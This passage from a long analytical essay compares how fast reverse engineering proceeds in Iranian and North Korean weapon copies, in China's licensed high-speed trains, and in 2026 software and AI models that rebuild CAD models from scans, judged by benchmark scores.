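The rule also explains some of the earlier cases. China's J-11B fighter flew on a Russian engine that China had bought, while the Tu-4 was delayed by equipment that Soviet officials had failed to buy abroad.

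A copier that buys the deep components depends on whoever sells them, as the small phone makers found when MediaTek turned to bigger customers. The risk is greater for governments under sanctions, which is why they put so much effort into smuggling ordinary commercial parts for weapons.

The rule also covers only the time needed to learn to make something. The German fuel can has no deep components, yet the British copies were slow to arrive. A firm that bought every part of an airliner would still need years to prove that the parts were safe together, whereas an integrator in Shenzhen could send a few thousand phones to market and see whether they sold.

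## Copying under sanctions in Iran and North Korea

Shenzhen's phone makers could buy the hardest part of a phone, the chip, from a company that wanted to sell it. Iran and North Korea are under sanctions and can't openly buy many of the parts their weapons need, so they copy some and smuggle others. Both governments also like to say they did everything themselves, so outsiders have to check the official dates against wreckage, seized cargoes and photographs.

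### Three Iranian copies

The Toophan is Iran's copy of the American TOW anti-tank missile. Iran bought TOWs in the 1970s, when it was an American ally, and reportedly arranged with the manufacturer, Hughes, to make them in Iran. The 1979 revolution ended that arrangement, and Iraq invaded the next year. Most accounts date series production of the Toophan to about 1988, nine years after the revolution and roughly fifteen after the first TOW deliveries.

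Iranian engineers can't have spent all that time copying. In 1985 and 1986 the United States secretly sold Iran about 2,000 more TOWs, partly through Israel, in what became the Iran–Contra affair. These missiles gave the engineers more examples to study but made a copy less urgent. Toophans have since been found in other countries' wars, and in December 2017 American officials exhibited one that they said had come from Yemen. The exhibited missile is good evidence that Iran makes the Toophan, but not that production began in 1988.

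The RQ-170 case has a more exact starting date, 4 December 2011, when Iran announced that it had brought down one of these secret American reconnaissance drones. Their flying-wing shape makes them hard for radar to detect. In May 2014 Iran displayed a look-alike beside the captured original, and that November it released film of what it said was the copy in flight. Outsiders first got hold of a copy in February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered from Syria. Israel recovered the wreck and said that its design came from the RQ-170.

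The earliest evidence of a flight therefore dates from about 35 months after the capture if one trusts the film, or about 74 months if only the wreck counts. The copy was smaller than the American aircraft, and a similar outline is only part of what hides a drone from radar. Nobody outside Iran seems to have published measurements of how visible the copy is or how its sensors compare.

The third case is the engine of the Shahed-136 attack drone. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons through their parts, reported in 2023 that the Iranian company Mado had made the engines found in wrecks in Ukraine. They were copies of the German firm Limbach's small engine, which Iran had obtained illicitly almost twenty years earlier. German prosecutors accused a businessman of shipping dozens more Limbach engines to Iran in 2008 and 2009, so the Iranian copy was probably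 not yet available in quantity, or not yet good enough.

| Iranian copy | Specimen obtained | Displayed | Flew or ran | Made in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toophan | 1970s | No reliable date | No reliable date | About 1988, by most accounts |
| RQ-170 look-alikes | December 2011 | May 2014 | November 2014 by Iran's account, February 2018 by the wreck | Claimed by Iran, with no independent count |
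| Limbach engine | Mid-2000s | No reliable date | By 2022, in wrecks in Ukraine | By 2022 |

The engine is the only one of the three for which independent examiners have confirmed both the origin of the design and the Iranian manufacturer. The start of its production went largely unrecorded because a two-stroke engine has less publicity value for Iranian leaders than a captured stealth drone.

### The standard account of the North Korean Scud

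The Scud-B is a Soviet ballistic missile that can carry a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres. The Soviet Union sold it to Egypt but not, officially, to North Korea. According to the usual history, North Korea got a few from Egypt, took them apart, and was making its own within a few years.

*A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez 1999) gives the most detailed account, based partly on interviews with unnamed officials. Egypt sent North Korea a small number of missiles and launch vehicles in 1979 or 1980. North Korean engineers finished prototypes by early 1984, and three of the six launches that April and September succeeded. Slow series production began in 1985 and full production in 1986. In June 1987 Iran agreed to buy 90 to 100 of the missiles for its war with Iraq.

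The starting date is uncertain. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea's Nuclear-Capable Missiles* puts the Egyptian shipment in 1976. Wertz and Lewis (2013, last updated by Lewis in 2024) prefer 1982 or 1983 in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, citing American government documents. The table compares each date with Bermudez's milestones.

| Egypt sent the missiles in | Years to the 1984 launches | Years to slow production (1985) | Years to full production (1986) |
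|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1979 or 1980 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| 1982 or 1983 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

It would be astonishing if North Korea made its copy in one year, but unremarkable if it took eight. 장 (2014), a South Korean researcher, blames part of the confusion on scholars who didn't check what defectors told them. One defector, who had reportedly worked at a North Korean weapons institute, said in 1999 that the country produced its first copy in 1981. In 2001 he said that it had imported copies in 1981 and built its own version only in 1984.

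Even in the standard account, North Korea did not work from artifacts alone. Bermudez writes that it apparently received Chinese help with engines, metals and airframes, and the Wisconsin Project says much the same. North Korea also had some ability to absorb foreign technology. During the 1970s it set up factories for Soviet-designed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, probably with Chinese assistance, and some of its engineers followed a Chinese ballistic missile project until China cancelled it in 1978.

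Bermudez also thinks that the 1984 prototypes had North Korean bodies and fuel tanks, but engines and guidance systems taken from original Scuds. If so, they were not yet full copies, because their core components were still Soviet. Six launches would have needed six engines, but a State Department paper cited by Wertz and Lewis says that Egypt sent only two missiles. A CIA handbook gives six missiles or launchers, which would be just enough if all six were missiles. If the State Department is right, North Korea either made engines by 1984 or got them from another source.

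### The case for Soviet missiles

The German rocket engineer Robert Schmucker argued in 1999 that North Korea's outside help came from Russia. His colleague Markus Schiller developed the argument in a report for the American research institute RAND, *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012), which compared five explanations of the program and judged one that he called "Bluff" the most plausible. Schiller's *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea’s Missile Program* (2019) concludes that North Korea never tried to copy the Scud-B, because the Soviet Union had supplied it with many.

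His main argument is the lack of tests. According to *The DPRK Missile Show* (Schmucker and Schiller, 2010), Germany flew its V-2 about 400 times before declaring it ready, early American and Soviet missiles needed about 100 flights each, and experienced countries still make at least a dozen. North Korea made six test flights, and nobody has confirmed the three failures among them. It then went six years without a confirmed launch before testing a longer-range Scud in 1990. It tested that missile once more in 1991 and was soon exporting it.

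Three successes in six flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. A government that put a missile with that record into production was either careless or already knew that the design worked. A copier knows that the original works, but doesn't know whether its own factory has made the copy properly.

Schiller also has physical evidence. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean freighter on its way to Yemen, and found Scuds on board. Photographs show that they matched Soviet ones down to the Russian lettering and the numbers on engine parts. When Iraq tried to copy the Scud in the 1980s, it had some parts made in Germany, and those parts looked different from the originals.

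He adds that a Warsaw Pact brigade with six Scud launchers had more than 300 support vehicles, many of them with specialised equipment, which North Korea would also have had to copy. The Soviet Union was retiring its Scuds and had large stocks to sell. It stopped making them in about 1987, the year North Korea's deliveries to Iran began.

Elleman and Werk (2016), in *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, compare North Korea's speed with that of other countries. The Soviet Union took five years to copy the V-2, even with German documents, equipment and engineers, and its version was worse than the original. Iraq largely failed to copy the engine of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, although it had 50 to 100 engines to examine. They say China needed more than five years to fly its copies of Soviet missiles, but its copy of the R-2 flew in November 1960, about three years after the first R-2s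 arrived, with Soviet help for most of that time.

### How well the case holds up

The comparison with other countries depends on the starting date. If Egypt sent the missiles in 1979 or 1980, North Korea took five or six years to begin production, about as long as the Soviet Union took with the V-2. North Korea had much less help, but it was also working a generation later. The copy looks impossibly fast only if the starting date is 1982 or 1983.

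Schmucker and Schiller go too far when they say that there is no proven case of reverse-engineering a missile and that reports of such cases should be dismissed as disguised transfers. If every apparent success counts as a transfer, no evidence could refute the claim. The Soviet K-13, copied from an American air-to-air missile, is a counterexample unless the documents a spy reportedly supplied make it count as a transfer. By 2019 Schiller claimed only that nobody had reverse-engineered a missile quickly.

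The Soviet Union's failure to protest North Korea's exports, which he finds suspicious, is weak evidence because the Soviets had themselves copied the B-29 and were in no position to complain about patents.

The *So San* photographs are harder to dismiss. An imitator can reproduce pointless details, as Tupolev's engineers did with the patch on the B-29, but Russian lettering on part after part more likely came from a Russian factory. However, the missiles date from 2002 or earlier and show only that North Korea was then selling Soviet missiles or missiles with many Soviet parts. It might also have been making its own.

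Iran's experience is ambiguous as well. Schiller cites Bermudez for the claim that Iran successfully launched at least 77 North Korean Scuds, but Bermudez says only that Iran fired about 77. Bermudez counts the missiles by target city, so his figures might omit any that blew up on the launch pad. Iran had bought 90 to 100, so a dozen or more are unaccounted for. The United Arab Emirates also bought some and reportedly found them so poor that it put them into storage, which would be surprising if they were well-kept Soviet originals.

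NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview*, however, points out that Iran's wartime launches gave North Korea performance data that it would otherwise have needed many test flights to collect. This helps explain why North Korea tested the later, longer-range Scud so little. It can't explain why North Korea was confident enough to begin production in 1985, two years before Iran received its first missile.

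The production figures are also inconclusive. Bermudez estimates that output reached eight to ten missiles a month in 1987 and 1988, but he partly inferred this from the number of missiles that North Korea exported and needed for its own army. If some of those missiles were Soviet, the factory's output was lower. Two years of production at his estimated rate would be roughly 190 to 240 missiles, and Schiller cites a report that the Soviet Union shipped about 240. The same missiles may appear in one account as output and in the other as imports.

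American intelligence at the time believed that North Korea had copied the Scud. The CIA's *Egypt* (1988), a secret assessment that the agency has since released, judged that Egypt was working on a Scud-like missile most likely based on a version that North Korea had engineered. It expected that Egypt could start series production the next year with North Korean help. Egypt already owned Scuds, so it wanted North Korea to help it make them, and a mere reseller would have had little to teach. But the CIA may have assumed that North Korea had copied the missile, and the released text has too many deletions to show the basis for its judgement.

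According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), American government analysts were also sceptical of Schmucker's theory that unemployed Russian scientists ran the North Korean program after the Soviet collapse. The theory can't explain the Scud-B, because its flights took place in 1984, before the collapse. Russian police did stop a group of engineers from the Makeyev bureau, which had designed the Scud, when they tried to fly to North Korea in October 1992, but that attempt is relevant only to later missiles.

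The most plausible explanation is probably that North Korea made the simpler parts of the missile early, used Soviet engines and guidance systems for longer than it admitted, and may have sold some complete Soviet missiles as its own. Nobody can say which parts were copies in 1985, and if this explanation is right, no single interval in the table is the time it took to copy a Scud.

### Engines that came later

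The dispute is now about newer missiles, for which there is more evidence. Wertz and Lewis describe three Soviet engines that North Korea copied in turn, starting with the Scud's. North Korea probably got information on the second engine, which came from a submarine missile, around the time of the Soviet collapse. It deployed a missile with that engine but didn't flight-test it until 2016, when only one launch is believed to have succeeded. That was more than twenty years after it probably got the design, much slower than with the Scud.

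The third engine, the RD-250, came from Ukraine. Ukrainian authorities arrested two North Koreans in July 2011 for seeking secret information on rocket engines. North Korea ground-tested a version of the RD-250 in September 2016 and launched missiles with that engine in 2017, including its first intercontinental ones. Elleman and Werk had written in 2016 that inexperience would slow the program. After the flights, Elleman argued that North Korea had most likely imported the engines, while an American official told Reuters that intelligence pointed to domestic production.

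In 2023 North Korea released a photograph of 28 missiles of a type that uses this engine, all in one factory. Wertz and Lewis take it as a sign of mass production, and by then a hidden stock of old engines had become a less convincing explanation. But the ability to make engines in 2023 is weak evidence that North Korea could make them in 1985. It may have claimed an ability in the 1980s that it acquired only decades later.

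### Why hidden help distorts copying times

Suppose a country obtains a foreign missile in 1980 and would need until 1992 to fly a copy without outside help. In 1985 it secretly buys engines, and the copy flies in 1986. A historian who knows about the missile but not the engines will record a copying delay of six years, when copying from the missile alone would have taken twelve. If a survey includes several such cases, its average will make reverse engineering look much faster than it is.

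Early displays also make the delay in copying look too short. A country can parade a model years before anything flies, as North Korea did with its large missiles in 2012, and Iran displayed its RQ-170 look-alike before it claimed to have flown one. Secrecy sometimes makes the delay look too long, since a factory may produce a weapon for years before outsiders see one. For weapons that governments want to boast about, errors that make the delay look too short are probably more common.

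A government has little reason to admit that it had foreign help with a weapon. Iran officially describes its Shahab-3 missile as its own development, but Schmucker and Schiller report that it was covered in Russian markings when it first appeared at an exhibition. Admitting foreign help would embarrass the government and endanger its supplier, and foreign buyers may pay more to a country that seems able to keep producing.

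### Parts from the open market

Much of the foreign content in newer Iranian and North Korean weapons is ordinary electronics. In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research reported that it had examined more than 500 components from Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. The components came from over 70 manufacturers, and companies based in the United States had made 82% of them. A North Korean ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 contained about 290 foreign electronic components, most of them made within the previous three years.

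Neither country had to copy a computer chip for these weapons because, as with the Shenzhen phones, the engineers designed around parts they could buy. However, they had to buy through intermediaries and couldn't ask the manufacturer for help. They may also have to redesign a circuit when a supplier disappears. According to Schiller, guidance was for decades potentially the hardest part of a missile, but progress in electronics has made its components fairly easy to obtain despite export controls. Engines remain the critical difficulty. A team copying a weapon today might therefore finish sooner than one in the 1980s without being any better at reverse engineering.

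Commercial parts also help investigators, because manufacturers often mark them with a production date. From these marks, Conflict Armament Research worked out that North Korea had assembled the Kharkiv missile no earlier than March 2023. The missile had gone from a North Korean factory to a Russian launcher within ten months, despite sanctions on both countries.

That trade has given North Korea a new source of hidden help. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute, reports that North Korea has gained know-how and sped up its weapons development by supporting Russia's war. Anyone who times its next missile from the first photograph to the first flight will have to account for Russian help.

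## Chinese high-speed trains, built with the makers' help

China openly made help from the makers a condition of buying foreign high-speed trains, whereas North Korea hid whatever help it had with its missiles. China's railways therefore show how fast an imitator can go when it pays the makers to teach it.

In 2004, the top speed of Chinese trains was 160 km/h, according to Caixin's *Blindfolds and Bullet Trains* (2011). Tadaharu Ohashi, chairman of the Japanese train maker Kawasaki Heavy Industries, advised China not to rush. Japan had spent 30 years raising its trains' speed to 300 km/h.

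### What China had before the contracts

Chinese engineers had already built fast trains of their own, but the railway could not rely on them. The best known, the China Star, cost the Ministry of Railways 130 million yuan and had a top speed of 270 km/h, according to a 2012 Caixin article that ChinaFile republished. An early version entered service in September 2001 but was withdrawn after six months because of faults and high costs. Another Chinese train, the Lanjian, often stood idle because of breakdowns.

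Liu Zhijun, who became minister in 2003, dropped the China Star and decided to buy foreign trains along with their technology. Experts at a meeting that year found the China Star well behind foreign trains in reliability, though one attendee told Caixin that Liu had chosen the experts to suit himself. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) quotes a ministry official's estimate that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up alone. The official was defending the policy, so he had reason to make the alternative look slow.

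China also had plenty of factories. Its two state-owned train makers, CSR and CNR, had 33 subsidiaries in 25 cities, and the ministry was by far their biggest customer. No foreign company could sell high-speed trains in China without the ministry's agreement. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a critical study from an American think tank, notes that many countries require some local manufacturing for large rail projects, but that forced technology transfer is unusual.

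### The contracts

On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. Each foreign maker had to agree in advance to transfer technology to a Chinese factory, and the trains had to carry a Chinese brand.

| Foreign maker | Contract | Trains | Chinese name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki (Japan) | October 2004 | 60: 3 finished, 6 as kits, 51 built in China | CRH2 |
| Alstom (France) | October 2004 | 60, divided in the same way | CRH5 |
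| Bombardier (Canada) | First bidding round | 40, through a joint venture | CRH1 |
| Siemens (Germany) | November 2005 | 60, through joint ventures | CRH3 |

Siemens lost the first round after asking for 350 million yuan a train and €390 million for its technology. Kawasaki's trains were slower and cost about 155 million yuan each. Siemens won its order the next year, when the ministry wanted trains that could run at 300 km/h. ChinaFile reports that Siemens eventually cut its technology fee to €80 million.

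Barrett writes that the Japanese companies Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology. But Kawasaki (2004) lists Hitachi in the group that won the order, so Hitachi presumably later agreed to supply part of the train.

The Kawasaki and Alstom orders moved from complete machines to kits to local production, as Soviet help with the J-5 fighter had. Fondazione Italia Cina (2011) puts the Chinese share of Alstom's last batch at 65%, so about a third of each train was still foreign.

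Under a typical contract, according to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016), Chinese engineers worked with the foreign makers to adapt the design to local conditions, and received blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training. They did not receive the principles behind the design or the supporting data. They might know how thick to make a panel, for example, without knowing how thin it could safely be. To develop a new version of the train, they had to reverse-engineer the reasoning behind the original.

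The teaching cost little compared with the trains. The ministry put its technology fees at 2.3 billion yuan, while a former science official, Jin Luzhong, put them at $500 million, or about 4 billion yuan. Jin also said the ministry had spent 55.3 billion yuan on 280 trains. The fees were therefore about 4% to 7% of the price of the trains, although the makers could also recover the cost of teaching through that price.

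### From the first order to the CR450

| Milestone | Date | Time since Kawasaki's contract |
|---|---|---|
| First CRH2 built in Qingdao | July 2006, the usual date | 21 months |
| First regular services | April 2007 | 30 months |
| CSR starts making its own faster version | December 2007 | 38 months |
| CRH380A enters service | Autumn 2010 | 6 years |
| Fuxing trains enter service | June 2017 | Almost 13 years |
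| CR450 design final | December 2026 | 22 years |

Index1520's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* dates the first high-speed services to a national timetable change completed in April 2007. These trains ran on upgraded older lines. China's first fully high-speed line, between Beijing and Tianjin, opened in 2008, according to the World Bank study *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019). By the end of 2017 the country had 25,162 kilometres of high-speed line.

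The CRH380 trains were faster versions of the imported designs. The Fuxing was the first family that Chinese engineers designed to common Chinese standards, so that trains from different factories could run coupled together. That work began in about 2012, after the engineers had spent several years building and repairing foreign designs, and took roughly five years.

No 400 km/h wheeled passenger train existed for China to copy, so the CR450's dates show how long China now takes to develop a train itself. Macao News' *CR450* dates the project to 2021, while Global Times' *China finalizes design of CR450, the world's fastest high-speed train* traces the research back to 2018. Two prototypes appeared in December 2024. Before settling the design, the railway ran 70 tests on complete trains and 600,000 kilometres of trial operation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : le train à grande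 vitesse le plus rapide au monde finalisé* (2026). Exame's *Trem-bala mais rápido do mundo entra em fase de testes operacionais* (2026) reports that the trials were half complete in early March 2026. The second half therefore took at most nine months, an average of at least 1,100 kilometres a day. The CR450 had still not entered commercial service when the railway announced the final design.

### Brakes, power electronics and bearings

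In 2004 the Chinese government let the German company Knorr-Bremse build a wholly owned factory in Suzhou without transferring its brake technology. ChinaFile reported in 2012 that the company had supplied 80% of the brake components on Chinese high-speed trains.

Brakes get harder to make as trains get faster, because a train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A train has about three times as much at 350 km/h as at 200 km/h. China State Railway says the CR450 can stop from 400 km/h in about the distance the current Fuxing needs from 350. Although the new train is 10% lighter, it has about 18% more energy to lose. If the claim is right, brakes on Chinese trains have improved a great deal, but the claim doesn't show when Chinese suppliers overtook Knorr-Bremse.

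Power electronics are the switches that control the current to the motors. Zhuzhou CSR Times Electric gained expertise in them by taking control of Dynex, a British maker, in 2008, and opened a large production line of its own in 2014. Chinese switches are therefore very unlikely to have replaced imported ones in quantity before the mid-2010s, about ten years after the first train contracts.

Of the three parts, the axle bearings are the hardest to pin down for when they became Chinese-made. They turn about 2,000 times a minute at 350 km/h while carrying several tonnes each, and a speck of impurity in the steel can start a crack. Kenh14's *"Con rồng" của Trung Quốc liên tiếp phá kỷ lục* relays the railway's 2026 list of home-developed CR450 parts, which includes wheelsets, roof-mounted current collectors and high-voltage connectors. The railway didn't list the bearings separately, so they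 may well be the last of the three to become Chinese-made.

### What the transfers did for other Chinese firms

Lin and colleagues used patents from 1996 to 2011 to find out whether the transfers led to new inventions. They made three comparisons at once: between cities with a CSR or CNR subsidiary and other cities, between the transferred technologies and all others, and between the years before and after 2004. Their estimate is roughly

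effect = (growth in transferred technologies − growth in other technologies, in receiving cities) − (the same difference in other cities)

A general boom in a receiving city therefore cancels out, as does a nationwide boom in railway patents.

The transfers raised patenting by 42% on this measure. When the researchers left out CSR, CNR and the ministry's certified suppliers, the effect was still 20%, so firms outside the railway industry seem to have learned too. These spillovers occurred almost entirely in cities whose universities had already patented in related fields, as one would expect if absorbing new technology takes existing expertise. The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technologies, and three runs produced a significant increase, about as many as chance would produce.

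The percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers used logarithms of patent counts, and many of the counts must have been zero, which has no logarithm. They presumably adjusted the zeros, and the choice of adjustment affects the result. The period after 2004 also includes a research program that two ministries began jointly in 2008. Barrett reports that it brought together 25 universities and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres, with nearly 10 billion yuan from the science ministry. Some of the extra patents probably came from that money rather than from the foreign blueprints.

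*Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), the later version of the study, also found higher productivity and faster revenue growth among firms near the recipients. The 2016 version had found no benefit from being in a city close to a receiving city. Both results can be true if the knowledge spread within cities but seldom between them.

### Copying or "re-innovation"

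Kawasaki says its licence limited the technology to trains for use in China. CSR ended the partnership in 2008, built faster versions on its own, applied for patents and offered the trains for export. Kawasaki planned to sue but backed down (Fitzpatrick, 2013, *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*), so no court examined the contract.

Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports a statement by the ministry that Chinese companies had learned from foreign trains and had been "re-innovating" the technology. The ministry's best-known evidence was that the CRH380A had 9,600 kilowatts of power, twice as much as the CRH2. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Kawasaki's original train already had about 9,600 kilowatts in Japan, spread over ten cars, and China had bought an eight-car version with fewer motors.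 Per car, the CRH380A had about 25% more power than the Japanese train.

That is still a real improvement, and it needed a body and wheels that could cope with the extra speed. A Siemens engineer was less impressed by the CRH380 trains derived from his company's design. He told Caixin they were the CRH3 with a reshaped nose. I think the engineers on both sides were describing a foreign design that Chinese factories had learned to modify. CSR therefore spent the 38 months before its faster version learning to modify a train that Kawasaki had taught it to build, so we can't infer from them how long it would have needed with only a finished train to study.

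### What the Wenzhou accident showed

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Investigators blamed serious design flaws in the signalling and control equipment, bad management and the mishandling of a lightning strike, according to Railway Gazette. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) adds that the government found errors in how officials bought the equipment.

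The train was moving at only about 100 km/h when it hit the other one, so the accident is poor evidence that Chinese trains were unsafe at high speed or that the factories had built them badly. It is better evidence of weak qualification, because the flaw got past whatever checks the buyer made and reached several lines. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, reports that the ministry recalled the flawed equipment and modified the controls on two other lines as well. *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology*, a *Wall Street Journal* report by Areddy and Shirouzu, said that the network contained imported signalling parts that local engineers couldn't fully understand.

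The government lowered train speeds that August, though it had already announced in April that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 km/h. Trains returned to 350 km/h between Beijing and Shanghai in September 2017. China had first run trains at that speed less than four years after the Kawasaki contract, but it took almost thirteen years to run them at that speed permanently.

### Compared with copies made without help

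The makers' help did little to shorten the time to the first unit. Qingdao produced its first CRH2 after 21 months, while the Tu-4 bomber flew 23 months after the order to copy the B-29. The gap was larger afterwards, as the trains were in regular service about nine months later and the Tu-4 needed about two more years to become fully operational. But help alone doesn't guarantee speed, since China took at least 28 years to make the Spey engine under licence.

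Trains are also easier to copy than bombers or fighters. A designer can add a few kilograms of steel where a part looks weak, the motors run at modest temperatures, and a train with a fault can usually stop on the track. An aircraft designer has little weight to spare, and aircraft engines work near the limits of their materials. This difference must explain some of the trains' quick progress after the first unit, but we can't tell from these cases how much.

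The China Star would be a better comparison, because the same industry built the same kind of product without foreign teachers. It ran but was unreliable. However, its whole budget of 130 million yuan was less than the price of one Kawasaki train, so it doesn't show what Chinese engineers could have done alone with the money the ministry later spent on foreign trains.

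## Automated recovery of designs from scans and binaries

Kawasaki gave Chinese engineers blueprints for its train. Without blueprints, a copier must measure the parts and make the drawings, as a thousand Soviet draughtsmen did for the B-29. Machines now do much of the measuring, and software can turn a clean scan into an editable model for a few cents a part. Similar tools work on software, chips and materials, but the results vary much more.

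### From an object to a mesh

A laser scanner sweeps a line of light across a part while a camera at a known angle records where the line falls, and software calculates the position of each point by triangulation. A good scanner is accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It can't measure anything the camera can't see, such as the bottom of a deep hole.

X-ray computed tomography (CT), the technique used in hospital CT scans, also shows the inside of a part. The machine takes X-ray pictures as the part turns, and a computer works out how strongly each small cube of the part absorbs X-rays. With a detector 2,000 pixels wide, a part that fills the view is about 2,000 cubes across. Larger parts are scanned in less detail because the cubes are bigger, about 0.01 mm wide in a 20 mm part and 0.1 mm wide in a 200 mm part. Thick steel is hard to scan because it absorbs most of the X-rays.

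The laser scanner produces a point cloud, a list of perhaps millions of coordinates. Software joins neighbouring points into a mesh, a surface made of small flat triangles. This step fills gaps by guesswork and tends to round off sharp edges.

A mesh is good enough for a picture or a 3D printer, but it lacks information that engineers and factories need. A computer-aided design (CAD) model records operations, such as drawing a rectangle, thickening it into a plate and cutting a hole through it, so an engineer can widen the hole by changing one number. Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *CADENA* that a mesh contains only triangles, with no holes or walls that anyone could edit. A factory also needs tolerances (the permitted range for each dimension) and assembly relations, such as which faces touch and which holes must line up, and a mesh contains neither.

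Someone who wants an exact copy could machine the part directly from the mesh, but the copy would reproduce the original's wear and the scanner's errors.

### How software writes a CAD program

Recent systems express a CAD model as a short computer program, with one line for each operation. To train such a system, researchers need many shapes paired with the programs that made them, but few real parts come with such a program. For *StepCAD*, Nehme and Ahmed (2026) therefore generated 1.5 million programs at random, within rules that imitate how engineers work, and ran each one to get its shape.

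Earlier systems wrote the whole program at once, without checking the result. The best systems of 2026 work step by step. CADENA draws the target part in green and its partial model in red on the same picture, so green areas show missing material and red areas show excess. CADENA then adds one operation, runs the program, and compares again.

*CADFather* (Savrasov, Elistratov and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model to direct several tools. The model can get the next operation from CADENA, adjust the numbers in an existing program, or use conventional geometry, which cuts the target into cross-sections and extends each one into a solid. Removing the geometry tool lowered the average score on mechanical parts by 0.11, while removing the number adjuster lowered it by less than 0.01.

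The usual score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume that both shapes occupy / volume that at least one shape occupies

An exact match scores 1. The table gives the average IoU that Savrasov and colleagues report for clean meshes.

| Test set | Best of five other systems | CADENA | CADFather |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD, 8,046 parts drawn by users of an online CAD program | 0.924 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
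| Fusion 360, 1,725 parts from real design work | 0.882 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| MCB, 5,000 mechanical components | 0.758 | 0.895 | 0.913 |

CADFather's MCB figure covers only the 58% of parts whose mesh encloses a measurable volume. CADFather got only 0.766 on a different score, which covers every part and compares the position and direction of the surfaces.

General-purpose models have improved quickly at this task. In May 2026, *CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 18,000 parts, giving each model a single picture of the part and no tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an IoU of 0.412. By October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.963 on another test, BenchCAD, when it could run code to draw and measure its own attempts, and 0.747 without those tools, according to figures that Savrasov and colleagues collected. Anthropic reported the BenchCAD scores itself,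 using 1,000 parts, and all of BenchCAD's parts come from computer programs.

CADFather scored 0.968 on BenchCAD and cost $0.046 a part, compared with $5.94 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.75 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison slightly favours CADFather because it received the mesh, while the others received four pictures. Its lowest scores were for helical springs and twist drills. At CADFather's price, modelling all 105,000 parts of the B-29 would cost less than $5,000, not counting scanning and checking.

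The groups that build the leading systems also wrote some of the tests. Doris's co-authors include Nehme and Ahmed, and the CADENA team assembled its own benchmark. All of these tests use single parts, so they don't measure whether software can work out how a machine's parts fit together.

### Real scans and simulated ones

Most published scores come from meshes exported from a perfect CAD model. Doris and colleagues also tested four specialised systems on artificially distorted meshes, and the systems' IoU scores fell by between 0.051 and 0.577. CADEvolve's fell the most, from 0.707 to 0.130.

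Kabisov, Kirichuk and colleagues (2026) simulated scanning more closely in *CADReasoner*. A virtual camera photographed each part from five viewpoints, and software rebuilt a mesh from the visible points. The researchers then cut random holes in the mesh to imitate the markers people stick on parts before scanning. On DeepCAD parts, these simulated scans lowered the score of an older system, CAD-Recode, from 0.892 to 0.712. CADReasoner, which was trained on simulated scans, fell only from 0.929 to 0.888. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar input, which more suitable training can fix.

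Tests on physical objects are rare. *GenCAD-3D* (2025) describes one in which the researchers 3D-printed 51 parts, each up to 60 mm long. They scanned every part in three positions, because the table hid the underside, then merged the scans and removed stray surfaces. The best version of their system averaged an IoU of 0.513, and 8 of its 51 programs produced no valid shape. Another version, which took the mesh as input, averaged 0.289 and failed on 24 parts.

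These scores are far below CADFather's, but the system was weak on clean data too. The version that scored 0.513 on real scans scored only 0.468 on a larger set of computer-made parts, so scanning didn't obviously hurt it. The mesh version did get worse on scans, falling from 0.437 to 0.289. The researchers also used the original CAD models to set the position and scale of each scan, which someone copying a part couldn't do. The best systems of late 2026 would very likely do much better on the 51 parts, but their main published results are for clean meshes.

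### A bracket with five holes

Suppose a copier scans an L-shaped aluminium bracket. Its base is 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with four bolt holes. A 10 mm plate rises 50 mm above the base and has one larger hole, a bore that holds a bearing. The measurements below are invented.

| Feature | What the scan shows | What the copier has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt holes | Diameters from 6.57 to 6.63 mm | That the designer chose 6.6 mm, a standard size for 6 mm bolts |
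| Spacing of the bolt holes | 80.03 mm | Whether the designer placed them relative to the edge or to the bore |
| Bore | Diameter of 20.012 mm | Whether the limits were 20.000 and 20.021 mm, a standard close fit, or much wider |
| Inside corner | Radius of about 5 mm | Whether the part needs this radius for strength |

Fitting a circle to the scanned points around a hole is routine. *Hierarchical Error Assessment of CAD Models for Aircraft Manufacturing-and-Measurement* (2025) does it to check the holes in aircraft parts. An aircraft factory can compare the result with the original CAD model, but someone copying a part without that model has to infer the bore's size limits from the bearing that sits in it. This is easy with the whole machine and hard with only the bracket.

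If software writes a CAD program for the bracket and leaves out all four bolt holes, the IoU is still 0.987 because the holes are so small. That equals CADFather's average on DeepCAD, so such a score can't show whether CADFather leaves out holes. BenchCAD is also a coarse test, since it compares shapes on a grid of 64 cells a side. On the bracket, each cell would be about 1.6 mm wide.

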